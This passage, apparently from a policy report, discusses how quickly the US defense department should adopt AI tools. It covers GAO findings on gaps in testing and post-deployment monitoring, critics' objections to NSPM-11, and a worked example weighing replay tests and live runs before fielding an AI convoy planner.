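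Some critics of the strategy accept part of this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that removing many barriers was long overdue. GAO auditors found that the department's test policies lag behind those of leading companies, which involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the auditors concluded that better testing could speed up delivery.

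Kane and Chaudhry complain that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They say it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which include Ender's Foundry. They also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators stop using tools when nobody has worked out how those tools fail.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for speed and requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of the AI that national security agencies adopt. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office to do this work and directs no money to it.

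A GAO review published in October suggests the staff shortage is real. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

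The department is also trying to make testing faster. In March it asked companies for software that can test and monitor AI models continuously, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports.

The convoy example suggests that replays are worth waiting for. They showed that, if the simulator is right, version 1 would have lost 13 more convoys in every 100 crossings than the staff plan. The replays take under two hours on a hundred machines, so skipping them would save almost no time.

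The case for adopting a planner quickly is much stronger when it offers a large gain. Suppose the staff plan succeeded in 40% of replays and the planner's in 80%, and the planner also did better against trained opponents. With ten crossings a month, each month of delay for further testing would mean about four more failed crossings. The staff should start using the planner under close limits while they continue the tests.

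The two sides conflict mainly over live runs, because extra computers cannot speed them up. A reliable comparison needs about 330 live runs of each plan, which few units could ever carry out, so requiring them would in effect ban the planner. If the tool only proposes plans, the staff can reasonably go ahead without these runs, provided that the accreditation report states that they are missing and someone keeps collecting live data.
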